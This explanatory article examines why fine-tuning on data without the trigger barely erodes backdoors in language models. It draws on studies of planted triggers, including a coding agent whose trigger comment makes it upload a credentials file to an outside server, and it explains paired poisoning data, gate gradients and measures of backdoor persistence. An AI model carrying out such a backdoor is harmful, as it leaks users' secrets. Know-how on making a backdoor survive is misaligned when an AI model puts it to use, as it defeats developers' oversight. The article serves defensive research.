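# Why training data without the trigger exerts little pressure on a language model's conditional behaviour

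## Backdoors, trigger-free training and what "pressure" means

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally. A language model can acquire a backdoor during training, usually because someone planted it. Developers often train the same model further for their own purposes on data that never contains the trigger, known as trigger-free, clean or benign data. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that this later training should leave the backdoor more or less intact because the model never meets the trigger and so nothing corrects its response to it. Training on example answers sometimes weakens a backdoor a great deal, while training by trial and reward mostly leaves it intact.

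NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to BadNets, an attack on image classifiers that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They put a small patch on some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choosing. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class.

Text works much the same way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question opens with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user's suggestion instead. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria Paris, uses an even milder case, in which fixed trigger sequences make a model continue English prompts in French or German. Triggers can also be textual styles and syntactic patterns, which *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*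 (2026) lists alongside inserted words and random strings. The difference between styles and random strings will matter below, because ordinary text contains plenty of styles but hardly any random strings.

### One model, two branches

In the usual formal language a model follows a policy, a rule π that takes whatever the model currently sees (the observation o) and returns probabilities for what it does next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, a study of backdoors in agents that browse the web and use software tools, write the backdoored policy as a rule with two cases. With t for the trigger and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, it comes to this:

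```
π_θ(o) = triggered policy of θ, at o    if o contains t
π_θ(o) = clean policy of θ, at o        otherwise
```

This describes what the model does on each input and does not imply that the network contains two separate sub-models with a switch between them. One set of parameters produces both branches, so an update computed only from clean-branch inputs still changes the parameters that produce the triggered branch. The question is how much that update changes triggered behaviour.

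Real models only approximate the two cases, and researchers measure how closely with two rates. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the probability that the model produces the backdoor behaviour on an input with the trigger added. The false triggering rate (FTR) is the same probability on the input without the trigger. A perfect two-branch policy has an ASR of 100% and an FTR of 0%. Both rates are needed because a model that misbehaves on every input also has an ASR of 100%, but it has no backdoor in the sense meant here.

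Names and formulas vary between papers. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the false triggering rate "ASR_clean". It also notes that, in classification tasks, researchers compute ASR only over examples that the model already got right, so ASRs from different papers are not always comparable.

The boundary between the branches is also less sharp than the formula suggests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, for each attack technique examined, the words tested in place of the trained trigger also brought out the harmful responses. "Contains t" therefore has to cover every input close enough to the trained trigger to set off the behaviour.

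### Two ways of training further

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect inputs with good answers and train the model to predict each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the example. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Because the answers come from outside the model, SFT can teach a response that the model would never have produced by itself, as long as the response is in the data.

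In reinforcement learning (RL), developers supply tasks and a scoring rule rather than example answers. The model makes its own attempts by sampling from its probabilities, so it can produce several different attempts at the same task. The scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A common variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), judges each attempt only relative to other attempts at the same task.

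For SFT, "trigger-free" means that no training example contains the trigger. For RL, it means that neither the task nor anything the model reads while working on it, such as a file or a web page, contains the trigger.

### Pressure

Pressure is the change in triggered behaviour that one training update produces on average. To put a number on it, take the backdoor loss, the negative log-probability that the model gives to the backdoor output on triggered inputs. A low backdoor loss means a strong backdoor. Then

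```
pressure = average of [backdoor loss after the update − backdoor loss before it]
```

where the average runs over the random choice of training examples (and, in RL, over the model's random attempts). A positive value means that the update weakens the backdoor, a negative value that it strengthens it.

ASR, the more obvious measure, is coarse for single updates. If a test always takes the model's most probable output, the probability of the backdoor behaviour could fall from 0.99 to 0.6 while ASR stays at 100%. ASR could then collapse within a few updates once another output becomes more probable. The backdoor loss reflects the fall in probability even while ASR is unchanged.

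Low pressure per update can still have a large effect over a whole run. If each update raised the backdoor loss by 0.001, to take an invented figure, 3,000 updates would raise it by 3, and the probability of the backdoor output would fall from 0.99 to about 0.05. Real drift need not be steady, but the example shows why we can't judge from "little pressure" alone whether a backdoor will survive, without also knowing the length of training.

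### Why the clean loss is the same for both models

If a backdoored copy of a clean model gives exactly the same probabilities as the original on every trigger-free input, the two models have the same SFT loss on trigger-free data, whatever the copy does when the trigger appears. That loss depends only on those probabilities. Likewise, in RL, the two models have the same expected reward on trigger-free tasks if they make the same attempts with the same probabilities on each task.

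*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this formally. An attacker replaces a function f with another function that disagrees with f at the trigger, but on at most a small share ε of inputs overall. The paper is about recognising a triggered input when it arrives, rather than removing the backdoor. The definition is still useful here because it implies that, among N inputs drawn independently, the chance that at least one exposes the difference is at most N times ε.

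Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it could return many different models with similar loss on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained identically except for something as arbitrary as the random seed could score equally well on ordinary held-out data but behave differently on tests of other conditions. A backdoored model and its clean counterpart are an extreme case, because they behave differently only on a tiny region of inputs.

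The equality means that the clean loss does not favour the clean model, but training on clean data may still shift the triggered branch in either direction as a side effect. The clean loss is rarely at its minimum when fine-tuning begins, so the parameters move, and the triggered branch depends on the same parameters.

### How often a rare string turns up by chance

All of this assumes that clean data don't contain the trigger, which is a safe assumption for a rare string. Khilar's phrase "Quartz ledger:" breaks into four tokens in a vocabulary of 49,152. If text were a uniformly random sequence of tokens, the phrase would begin at any given position with probability 1 in 49,152⁴, or about 1 in 5.8 × 10¹⁸. In 5,000 clean transcripts of 32,768 tokens each, or about 164 million positions, the expected number of chance appearances would be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The largest model Khilar tested has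 a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, which would make a four-token phrase about 90 times rarer.

Text is not uniformly random. But even if each of the four tokens appeared once in every 1,000 positions, roughly fifty times the uniform rate, the expected count would rise only to 0.00016, or about one chance in 6,000 that the phrase appears anywhere in the data. This estimate still treats the four tokens as independent, which is badly wrong for stock phrases. A trigger like "thank you very much" would appear many times.

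Near-variants of the trigger also reduce the margin. If 10,000 variants also set off the behaviour, each as common as the original under the generous assumption, the expected count rises to about 1.6. The calculation does not apply to a trigger that consists of a style or a sentence structure.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports 512 unprompted samples from a model with a looser, semantic trigger, an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, a plain question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and even that would not have activated it. Triggering text is therefore rare in what the model writes unprompted. However, zero hits in 512 samples only puts the true rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, and at 0.6% a collection of 5,000 short texts would still contain around 30 triggering ones.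 Data assumed to be free of a semantic trigger should therefore be checked for it.

### The coding-agent study

The experiment by Zhan and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the most useful single test of the argument because it follows a backdoor through both kinds of training in sequence. A language model works as a software engineering agent that reads a bug report, opens files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. The trigger is a code comment with the words TEST MODE between vertical bars, which may appear in the task description or in a file the agent opens. The backdoor behaviour is a command that uploads a file of credentials to an outside server. The experiment models the threat to a developer who downloads and adapts someone else's model without knowing what is in it.

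The experiments used three open Qwen models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. The largest belongs to a newer generation, so a difference between it and the other two may not be due to size.

The backdoored models did not perform the same as the originals. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, the original 30B model resolved 101 and its backdoored version only 20. The 3B and 7B models improved, from resolving none to resolving 2.7% and 4.3%, probably because the data used to install the backdoor also contained normal agent work. The equal-loss argument is therefore an idealisation in this study, because clean training had lost performance to repair in the 30B model, though nothing in the clean data pointed to the trigger.

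Each model then went through the developer's two stages. SFT ran for 3,000 updates of eight examples each on 5,000 transcripts of successfully completed tasks, nearly five passes through the data, with the loss computed only on tokens the agent wrote. RL followed with 150 steps of GRPO on a pool of 1,600 tasks, with four attempts per task. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it resolved the issue, partial credit for similarity to the reference solution if it produced a patch that didn't resolve the issue, and 0 if it produced no patch. The reward had no term for safety or for leaking credentials.

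Besides their method, the two stages differed in learning rate, which scales the size of each update. It was 5 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT and at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ in RL, at least a hundred times smaller. The amount of RL also varied by model, with 128 attempts per step for the 7B and 30B models and 32 for the 3B model. Any comparison of how SFT and RL affected the backdoor has to account for these differences.

The team tested the model on two versions of each of 100 partial transcripts, one with the trigger and one without. The transcripts came from distinct tasks that appear in none of the training sets. The model wrote one continuation of each version, always taking the most probable next token. An attack counted as successful only if the continuation contained a working call with the right command, file and destination; mentioning the command in prose did not count. In the main setting, the trigger sat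 at a random eligible place in the transcript. In a second setting, it sat at the earliest eligible place, so the agent had very little history before it. Some supplementary analyses use an earlier division of the data in which a few sets shared transcripts, so numbers from the two divisions should not be mixed.

With 100 test cases, a measured ASR of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so shifts of one or two points between stages are well within noise. A count of zero false triggers in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

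## Why the supervised gradient barely reaches the triggered pathway

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters even when the loss doesn't favour the clean model over the backdoored one. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes, so a parameter whose gradient is close to zero barely moves. The usual explanation for a backdoor's survival is that the triggered pathway, meaning the parameters and internal activity that produce the backdoor behaviour, has gradients very close to zero on ordinary inputs.

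### Probability minus target

At each position in an answer, the model gives every token k in its vocabulary a score z_k. A function called softmax turns the scores into the probabilities p_k. With y for the correct token, the SFT loss at that position, also known as the cross-entropy, is L:

```
p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)
L   = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)
```

To see how the loss responds to one score, differentiate L with respect to z_k. The derivative of the logarithm of the sum is exp(z_k) divided by the sum, which is p_k again. The term −z_y contributes −1 if k is the correct token and nothing otherwise. So

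```
∂L/∂z_k = p_k − t_k      where t_k = 1 if k = y, and 0 otherwise
```

The gradient on each token's score, called the residual, is the model's probability for that token minus the target probability. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to the correct token and 0.07 and 0.03 to two others. The residuals are −0.1, +0.07 and +0.03, so an update raises the correct token's score and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities. An incorrect token that already has almost no probability therefore has a gradient close to zero.

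The scores are outputs of the network, so the gradient on a parameter θ follows from the chain rule:

```
∂L/∂θ = Σ_k (p_k − t_k) · ∂z_k/∂θ
```

An example therefore changes θ only if the model's prediction is off and its scores are sensitive to θ on that input. Zhan and colleagues computed the loss only on tokens that their coding agent wrote, so a file the agent reads contributes no residuals and affects the update only through the tokens the agent writes afterwards.

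### A model with one gate

A toy model shows what this means for a backdoor. It has two possible outputs, good and bad. The good output's score is fixed at 0, and the bad output's score is

```
z = b + g(x)·v
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))      (probability of the bad output)
```

Suppose the logit of the bad output is z = b + v·g(x), where b is a baseline, v is the strength of the backdoor, and g(x) is a gate that is near 0 on ordinary inputs and near 1 on triggered ones. Setting b = −8 and v = 20 makes the behaviour almost perfectly conditional on the trigger. When the gate is 0.001, z is −7.98 and the bad output has a probability of about 0.00034. When the gate is 0.999, z is 11.98 and the probability is above 0.99999.

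Now fine-tune on a clean example, for which the correct answer is the good output. The target for the bad output is 0, so its residual is just p, and

```
∂L/∂b = p
∂L/∂v = g·p
```

The gradient on v is the gate's value times the output error. Both are small because the gate is nearly closed and the model already gives the bad output hardly any probability. With the values above, the gradient is 0.001 × 0.00034, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷.

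The detector has parameters of its own. Let g = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the detector's raw score for the input. The slope of this curve is g(1−g), so

```
∂L/∂s = p · v · g(1−g)
```

The factor g(1−g) peaks at 0.25 when the gate is half open and drops to about 0.001 when g is 0.001 or 0.999, so a gate that is nearly closed or nearly open is hard to move. The table compares the clean example with a triggered example that has the correct, harmless answer, which a developer who knew the trigger would use to remove the backdoor.

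| Gradient on | Formula | Clean example (g = 0.001) | Triggered example, correct answer (g = 0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline b | p | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 |
| strength v | g·p | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 |
| detector score s | p·v·g(1−g) | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 |

The gradient for v is about three million times as large on the triggered example as on the clean one. At a learning rate of 1, about 13 updates on triggered examples would lower v from 20 to roughly 8, where the bad output's probability falls below one half. The same change would take about 35 million updates on clean examples at that learning rate, if the residual stayed constant.

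The residual shrinks during clean training because b is learning too. The clean gradient on b is a thousand times larger than the one on v, so b absorbs most of the correction. After 3,000 clean updates at a learning rate of 1, b has fallen from −8 to about −8.7, which halves the residual and therefore the gradient on v. The triggered score has fallen from 12 to 11.3, far too little to change the output. Almost all of that drop comes through b, the toy model's one shared parameter, which contributes to the score with or without the trigger. Real networks share much more between the triggered and untriggered branches.

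The ratio of three million also explains why the absence of the trigger matters so much. The clean stage in the coding-agent study processed 24,000 examples (3,000 updates of eight examples each). In the toy model, a single accidental trigger followed by a harmless answer would put about 120 times as much gradient on v as all 24,000 clean examples combined.

### Detector weights and switched-off units

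If a detector's raw score s is a weighted sum of input features plus an offset, the gradient on each weight is ∂L/∂s times the value of its feature. A feature that appears only with the trigger has a value of zero on clean data, so the gradient on its weight is exactly zero there. Weights on features that the trigger shares with ordinary text do get a gradient. The coding agent's trigger, the TEST MODE comment, has both kinds of feature. Clean code contains many comments, so a weight that responds to comments in general keeps receiving updates, while one that responds only to the exact phrase does not.

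The gradient can also vanish completely in a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the backdoor runs through a unit with output a = max(0, u·x + c), which contributes a·v to the bad output's score. If u·x + c is negative on a clean input, a is zero, and so is the gradient on v, which is a times the residual. The unit's slope is also zero, so u and c get no gradient either. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, gave this explanation for why clean fine-tuning failed to remove some backdoors from image and speech classifiers. A unit that is off on every clean input gets no gradient from clean training unless changes in earlier layers turn it on.

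Most current language models use smooth relatives of the ReLU. A common one, SiLU, outputs x / (1 + exp(−x)). At an input of −5, its output and slope are both about −0.03, much larger in magnitude than the toy model's gate of 0.001. For these models, we can conclude at most that the gradient is close to zero.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) formalises a similar idea for gated deep linear networks, in which each pathway is on for some inputs and off for others. Its central result is that a pathway's learning depends only on the statistics of the examples for which it is on. In such a network, a pathway that is off on all clean data would learn nothing from that data. In one demonstration, on the exclusive-or problem, a gated network with four pathways, each active on one example, learned in nearly the same way as a standard ReLU network. The result doesn't carry over directly to backdoors,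 because the theory takes the gates as given, while a language model learns its trigger detector during training.

### Why the gate is closed

So far the closed gate has been an assumption. The main reason to expect one is the data that people use to plant a backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) writes the training objective as a sum:

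```
total loss = clean loss + λ · backdoor loss
```

Here λ sets the weight of the backdoor loss. The clean loss goes up whenever the bad output leaks into normal behaviour.

Pairing makes that penalty much sharper. Zhan and colleagues inserted their backdoor with 2,345 pairs of transcripts. The two transcripts in a pair share the same context, but one has the trigger and the malicious command, and the other has no trigger and the agent's normal response. The model can't reduce its loss on both by relying on the task or the style of the code, because only the trigger distinguishes the two contexts. If all the triggered examples had come from, say, Python web projects and all the normal ones from elsewhere, the model could have learned to misbehave in web projects generally, and its gate would have been open on plenty of clean data.

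Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on equal numbers of harmful questions with and without a trigger of three Latin words. The questions with the trigger had harmful answers and the others had refusals. The backdoors in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* depend on a prompt's meaning, so leaving out a fixed string would not produce a useful contrast. About 5% of the training examples met the trigger condition, another 5% were near misses that were similar in meaning but had ordinary helpful answers, and the remaining 90% were general instruction data.

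Training of this kind penalises an open gate only to the extent that the gate makes the bad output more likely. In the toy model the penalty depends on b + g·v, and because b is −8, the gate can open some way before the bad output becomes likely. At g = 0.1 the probability of the bad output on a clean input is 0.0025, and the gradient on v is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 700 times larger than before. At g = 0.3 the probability is 0.12 and the gradient is 0.036, only 28 times smaller than for a triggered example. Even at g = 0.3, the model would give the good output on every clean test that always takes the most probable answer.

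That limits what the false triggering rate can establish. Zhan and colleagues found no false triggers among their 100 clean test cases at any point they checked during RL, and none in 70 further evaluations while they extended SFT on the 7B model. The 70 evaluations reused the same 100 cases, so they add much less evidence than 7,000 independent tests would. All of these checks also came after the main 3,000 updates of clean SFT, which itself penalises leakage. Most importantly, the tests looked only at the most probable output, so a gate of 0.3 would have given the same result as one of 0.001. The result therefore rules out a wide-open gate but gives little information about how nearly closed the gate is, which determines the size of the gradient.

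Souly and colleagues tested the boundary with a different measure, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often a model behaves normally when the trigger is replaced with a similar-looking but distinct one. One of their Llama models, which had 100 triggered examples among 1,000 in its training data, complied with 96% of harmful questions containing the real trigger. It behaved normally on all the questions with no trigger and on 93% of those with a near-trigger, so its backdoor was fairly specific to the real trigger. This was a single model, picked at random. The neuron-pruning study found substitute words that set off the behaviour under every attack it examined, which suggests that other backdoors are much less specific.

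Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family to switch from English to German after a trigger. Near-trigger accuracy dipped after a few batches of poisoned data, then quickly returned to nearly 1.0 when ordinary pretraining resumed, while the response to the real trigger faded far more slowly. Ordinary text would almost never contain the trigger or the near-triggers, yet training on it changed the response to near-triggers, which corresponds to narrowing the gate in the toy model. Some of the detector's parameters must therefore have been getting a useful gradient from this text, probably through features that near-triggers share with it.

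The coding-agent study also included two versions of the 7B model that had lost their selectivity. With the gate open, they produced the malicious command on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger. Clean SFT cut the attack success rate of both to 0% within the first pass through the data, about 625 updates, whereas the selective 7B model still responded to the trigger some of the time after all 3,000 updates. The gate argument predicts this difference, because every clean example can act as a correction when the gate is open.

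Zhan and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since both leaky versions also had negative gradient compatibility, meaning that clean updates initially pushed toward weakening the backdoor. But the version that fired on 99% of clean inputs had a compatibility of −0.058, while the selective model's was −0.079. If compatibility alone determined the rate of erosion, the selective model should have eroded at least as fast. That leaky version started with a somewhat weaker backdoor, so the open gate is the likeliest explanation but not the only possible one.

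### How small the residual is

The other small factor, the residual, depends on how well the model already fits the fine-tuning data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) looked at this in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor triggered by blending a whole image into the picture, then fine-tuned it for 100 passes on 5% of the clean training images. Accuracy on clean images was 93.44% before fine-tuning and 92.48% after, while the attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

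Zhu and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival to the classifier having already fitted the clean images. In the first batch of fine-tuning, the gradients on all 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer were very small, which supports the small-residual half of the argument. But the neurons most associated with the backdoor had gradients about as large as the others. A closed gate should have made them noticeably smaller, so the experiment gives no sign of one in that layer. A good fit to clean data also doesn't guarantee that a backdoor survives. The same fine-tuning cut the success rate of a BadNets-style patch trigger from 93.79% to 1.70% on a model with similar clean accuracy.

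Developers mostly fine-tune a language model because it does not yet do what they want, so the residuals are usually not small. Suppose the model gives a token in a clean example a probability of 0.6, so that the residual is −0.4, and suppose the triggered pathway has some influence on that token's score as well as on the bad output's. With the gate at 0.001, the gradient on the pathway's strength is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴ in size, more than a thousand times the toy figure. The 3B and 7B agents in the coding study could resolve hardly any benchmark issues when clean SFT began, so they had a lot to learn from it. In cases like these, the closed gate has to account for nearly all of the reduction in the gradient.

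The toy model doesn't show this because its pathway affects only one output. In a language model, the internal activity that leads to an upload command may also change the probabilities of ordinary commands, file names and punctuation, each of which has its own residual.

### What else the toy model leaves out

The calculation above assumes plain gradient descent, where a tiny gradient means a tiny step, but many fine-tuning runs use Adam or AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. A parameter whose gradient is always 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ then moves almost as far per update as one whose gradient is always 1. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that Zhan and colleagues used for SFT, it could move by up to 0.15 in 3,000 updates. That would be negligible for a single strength of 20, but a real pathway's strength comes from many weights, most of them far smaller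 than 1, and a shift of 0.15 in each would be enormous.

In practice, gradients that change sign from batch to batch cancel much of this movement. The normalisation also has no effect on a gradient of exactly zero. Still, with Adam, gradient size is a poor guide to how far a parameter moves, so the factor of three million can't be read as a ratio of actual changes.

A real trigger detector is also much more spread out than a single gate. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a trigger of nine Latin tokens that makes an 8-billion-parameter model, Gaperon-8B, switch from English to French. The model combines the nine tokens over the first 10% to 20% of its layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and locates the trigger representation between 7.5% and 25% of the way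 through the layers. A detector built up over several layers has many intermediate parts, and ordinary text can activate some of them. A fragment of the Latin phrase, or just a Latin word, might partly activate one step without switching the output to French.

The toy model is harder to apply to the part of the pathway after the detector, because it assumes that v serves only the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that the attention heads active under the trigger, components that move information between positions in the text, overlap substantially with the heads that the model uses for ordinary French or German. If so, a French document in the clean data puts gradient on part of the triggered pathway even without the trigger. That gradient would mostly help the model write French, so it might well preserve the components that the backdoor uses.

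There is also evidence that triggered and ordinary processing are partly separate. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* used probes, simple classifiers that predict the current language from the model's internal activity. Through the middle and late layers, the probes classified the triggered text as English, even though the model was about to write French. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which studies trigger-dependent misbehaviour that models learn accidentally from training data, likewise suggests that the conditional and unconditional forms of a misbehaviour have separable representations. This suggestion rests partly on earlier work about broad and narrow misalignment, but it might explain why a mitigation can suppress one form and leave the other.

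The two findings on language switching are compatible, since a model can use the same attention heads for triggered and ordinary French while its activity differs in other respects. Both findings come from one family of models with triggers planted during pretraining. A triggered command that uploads credentials may share fewer components with the model's ordinary behaviour than triggered French does, or many more if the model is a coding agent that routinely runs shell commands.

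## How clean updates can still change triggered behaviour

The closed gate protects only parameters that the trigger alone activates. Many of the parameters that produce a backdoor's output are probably also used for ordinary behaviour, such as writing the coding agent's usual shell commands, so clean updates to them change the backdoor too. The size and direction of that change depend on how the gradients of the ordinary and triggered behaviours align.

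### How much the two branches share

The clearest measurements of sharing come from the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after three Latin words. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* describes a search for the attention heads that carry the trigger's signal. The researchers ran each model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or one of ten invented Latin phrases of the same length. They copied each head's average activity from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. To find the heads for ordinary language, they used text without the trigger and copied activity from French or German runs into English runs.

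Three to six of the ten most influential heads for the trigger were also among the ten most influential for ordinary language, depending on the model and the language. This overlap corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for random lists. Disabling the shared German heads made the models worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in an ordinary German context. Disabling the shared French heads had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models, perhaps because their training data contained so much French that it is close to a default for them.

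*LLM Forensics* examines the 1B and 8B models in more detail using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch to French. Features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, had much more effect on the switch. In the best run, removing a selected set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French by 79 percentage points. Later features tracked the output language.

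If detection and output are separate in this way, clean data such as ordinary French text trains the parameters that produce French but hardly changes the ones that recognise the Latin phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* leaves open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components to the same degree.

### The effect of one clean update

Let G_bd be the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl the gradient of the clean SFT loss, both at the model's current parameters θ. Each is a list with one number per parameter. A plain gradient step on clean data subtracts η times G_cl from θ, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the backdoor loss changes by its slope times the distance moved, added up over all parameters:

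```
θ' = θ − η·G_cl
L_bd(θ') ≈ L_bd(θ) + G_bd · (θ' − θ)
         = L_bd(θ) − η·(G_bd · G_cl)
```

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and sums the results. If the sum is positive, the step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss, so clean training strengthens the backdoor, and if the sum is negative, clean training weakens it. Zhan and colleagues base their explanation of erosion during SFT on this formula.

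A parameter contributes to the sum only if both gradients are non-zero there. Detector parameters with almost no clean gradient therefore contribute almost nothing, however much the backdoor depends on them. This is why nearly all of the small erosion in the gated toy model came through its one shared parameter. To first order, the pressure on the backdoor is the change in the formula averaged over random batches. Batch-to-batch noise cancels in this first-order term because the batch gradients average to the full clean gradient.

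### Compatibility and strength

Zhan and colleagues split the formula into two quantities that they can measure before clean training begins:

```
compatibility  C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖
strength       S = −log(L_bd + ε)
```

Here ‖G_bd‖ is the length of the backdoor gradient, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Gradient compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. It has the same sign as their inner product, but it scales with the size of the clean gradient, so it has no fixed range, unlike a cosine. Backdoor strength is high when the backdoor loss is low. The table gives gradient compatibility and backdoor strength for the three coding agents immediately after the backdoor was planted, along with the backdoor loss calculated from each strength, assuming ε is negligible.

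| Model | Strength S | Implied backdoor loss | Compatibility C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.121 |
| 7B | 10.9 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.079 |
| 30B | 10.0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.135 |

All three compatibilities are negative, so the first clean updates should weaken all three backdoors. The 7B model has the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the most attack success after SFT (20%, against 8% for 3B and 7% for 30B). The 3B and 30B models rank in opposite order on backdoor strength and compatibility, but their attack success differs by only one percentage point, so we can't tell from this comparison which measure matters more.

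The negative compatibilities seem to come from sharing between clean and triggered behaviour rather than from chance. Random updates would almost never line up with any particular direction in parameter space. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, a theoretical paper on why fine-tuning damages safety behaviour, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that the expected damage from random updates is the behaviour's average sensitivity over all parameters, which is tiny when the behaviour depends on only a few directions. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, a random gradient's component along any fixed direction is roughly the gradient's length divided by 84,000, so a clean gradient would need a length of about 6,600 to produce a component of 0.079 by chance. Zhan and colleagues don't report the length, but developers commonly clip gradients to a length of around 1 in fine-tuning. Real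 gradients cluster in far fewer directions than the model has parameters, so this calculation overstates how surprising the alignment is.

The direction of the change also has a natural explanation, though nobody has tested it here. A triggered transcript is an ordinary transcript plus one comment. Clean training raises the scores of ordinary commands at the points where the agent acts, and most of what the model uses to recognise those points is still there when the comment appears. The scores of ordinary commands should therefore rise somewhat in triggered transcripts too, making the upload less likely.

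### Strength as a head start

A backdoor loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ means that the 7B model gives the malicious continuation a probability of about 0.99998 on triggered inputs. The output is saturated, meaning it is so close to certain that the residuals on its tokens are almost zero. The backdoor gradient is a product of these residuals and the sensitivity of the scores, so it is almost zero as well. According to the formula, one clean update can therefore hardly change the backdoor loss, whatever the compatibility.

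It would be a mistake to conclude that clean training leaves a saturated backdoor alone. Suppose that a single token decides the output, and let m be the lead of its score over the alternatives on a triggered input. Then

```
L_bd = log(1 + exp(−m)) ≈ exp(−m)      so  S ≈ m
G_bd ≈ −L_bd · ∇m                      (∇m = gradient of the lead)
change in m per clean update ≈ η·‖∇m‖·C
```

Strength is therefore roughly the backdoor's lead in score, about 10.9 for the 7B model. The real command has many tokens, whose losses add up, so S mostly reflects the least certain of them. The last line follows because dividing by ‖G_bd‖ in the definition of compatibility cancels the tiny factor L_bd. A negative compatibility reduces the lead at a rate that does not depend on how small the backdoor loss is.

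Suppose, for illustration, that each clean update lowers the lead by 0.0035. After 1,500 updates the lead has fallen from 10.9 to 5.65, but the backdoor output still has a probability of 0.996. The probability falls to 0.90 after 2,500 updates and 0.60 after 3,000. A test that always takes the most probable token would show a working backdoor on this input until about update 3,100 and no backdoor after that. At the same rate, a backdoor with a strength of 5.5 would be gone by about update 1,600. Triggered inputs have different leads, so attack success would fall more gradually over a whole test set than on any one input.

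This calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate will vary in practice. It still shows why the initial strength should matter so much, since clean training has to eliminate the whole lead before the output changes.

### The first-order picture is local

Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of strength by comparing variants of one backdoored model with compatibilities close to zero, between −0.009 and 0.008. After the same clean SFT, the weakest variants still responded to 23% of triggered inputs and the strongest to as many as 95%. They also compared variants of similar strength but different compatibility in two groups, with strengths of 12.8 to 13.0 and 14.5 to 14.8. Attack success after SFT generally rose with compatibility in both groups, with some exceptions. Each variant had at least two SFT runs. Both comparisons used the earlier division of the data, with its partial overlaps,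 and separate strength from compatibility only approximately.

The direction of these results fits the first-order account, but the amount of erosion doesn't. The variants' compatibility was at most 0.009 in magnitude, against 0.079 for the ordinary 7B backdoor, so clean updates should at first wear down the lead about nine times more slowly, if at all. Yet the weakest variants lost more than three quarters of their attack success. A separate 7B variant had a strength of 5.5 and a compatibility of +0.006, and it never fired on clean test inputs. The formula predicts that the first clean updates strengthen its backdoor slightly, but after 3,000 clean updates the attack success rate was 5%.

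Zhan and colleagues state that their analysis is local. It uses the gradients at the start of clean training, and both gradients change as the parameters move, so the compatibility can be near zero at the first update and clearly negative by the hundredth.

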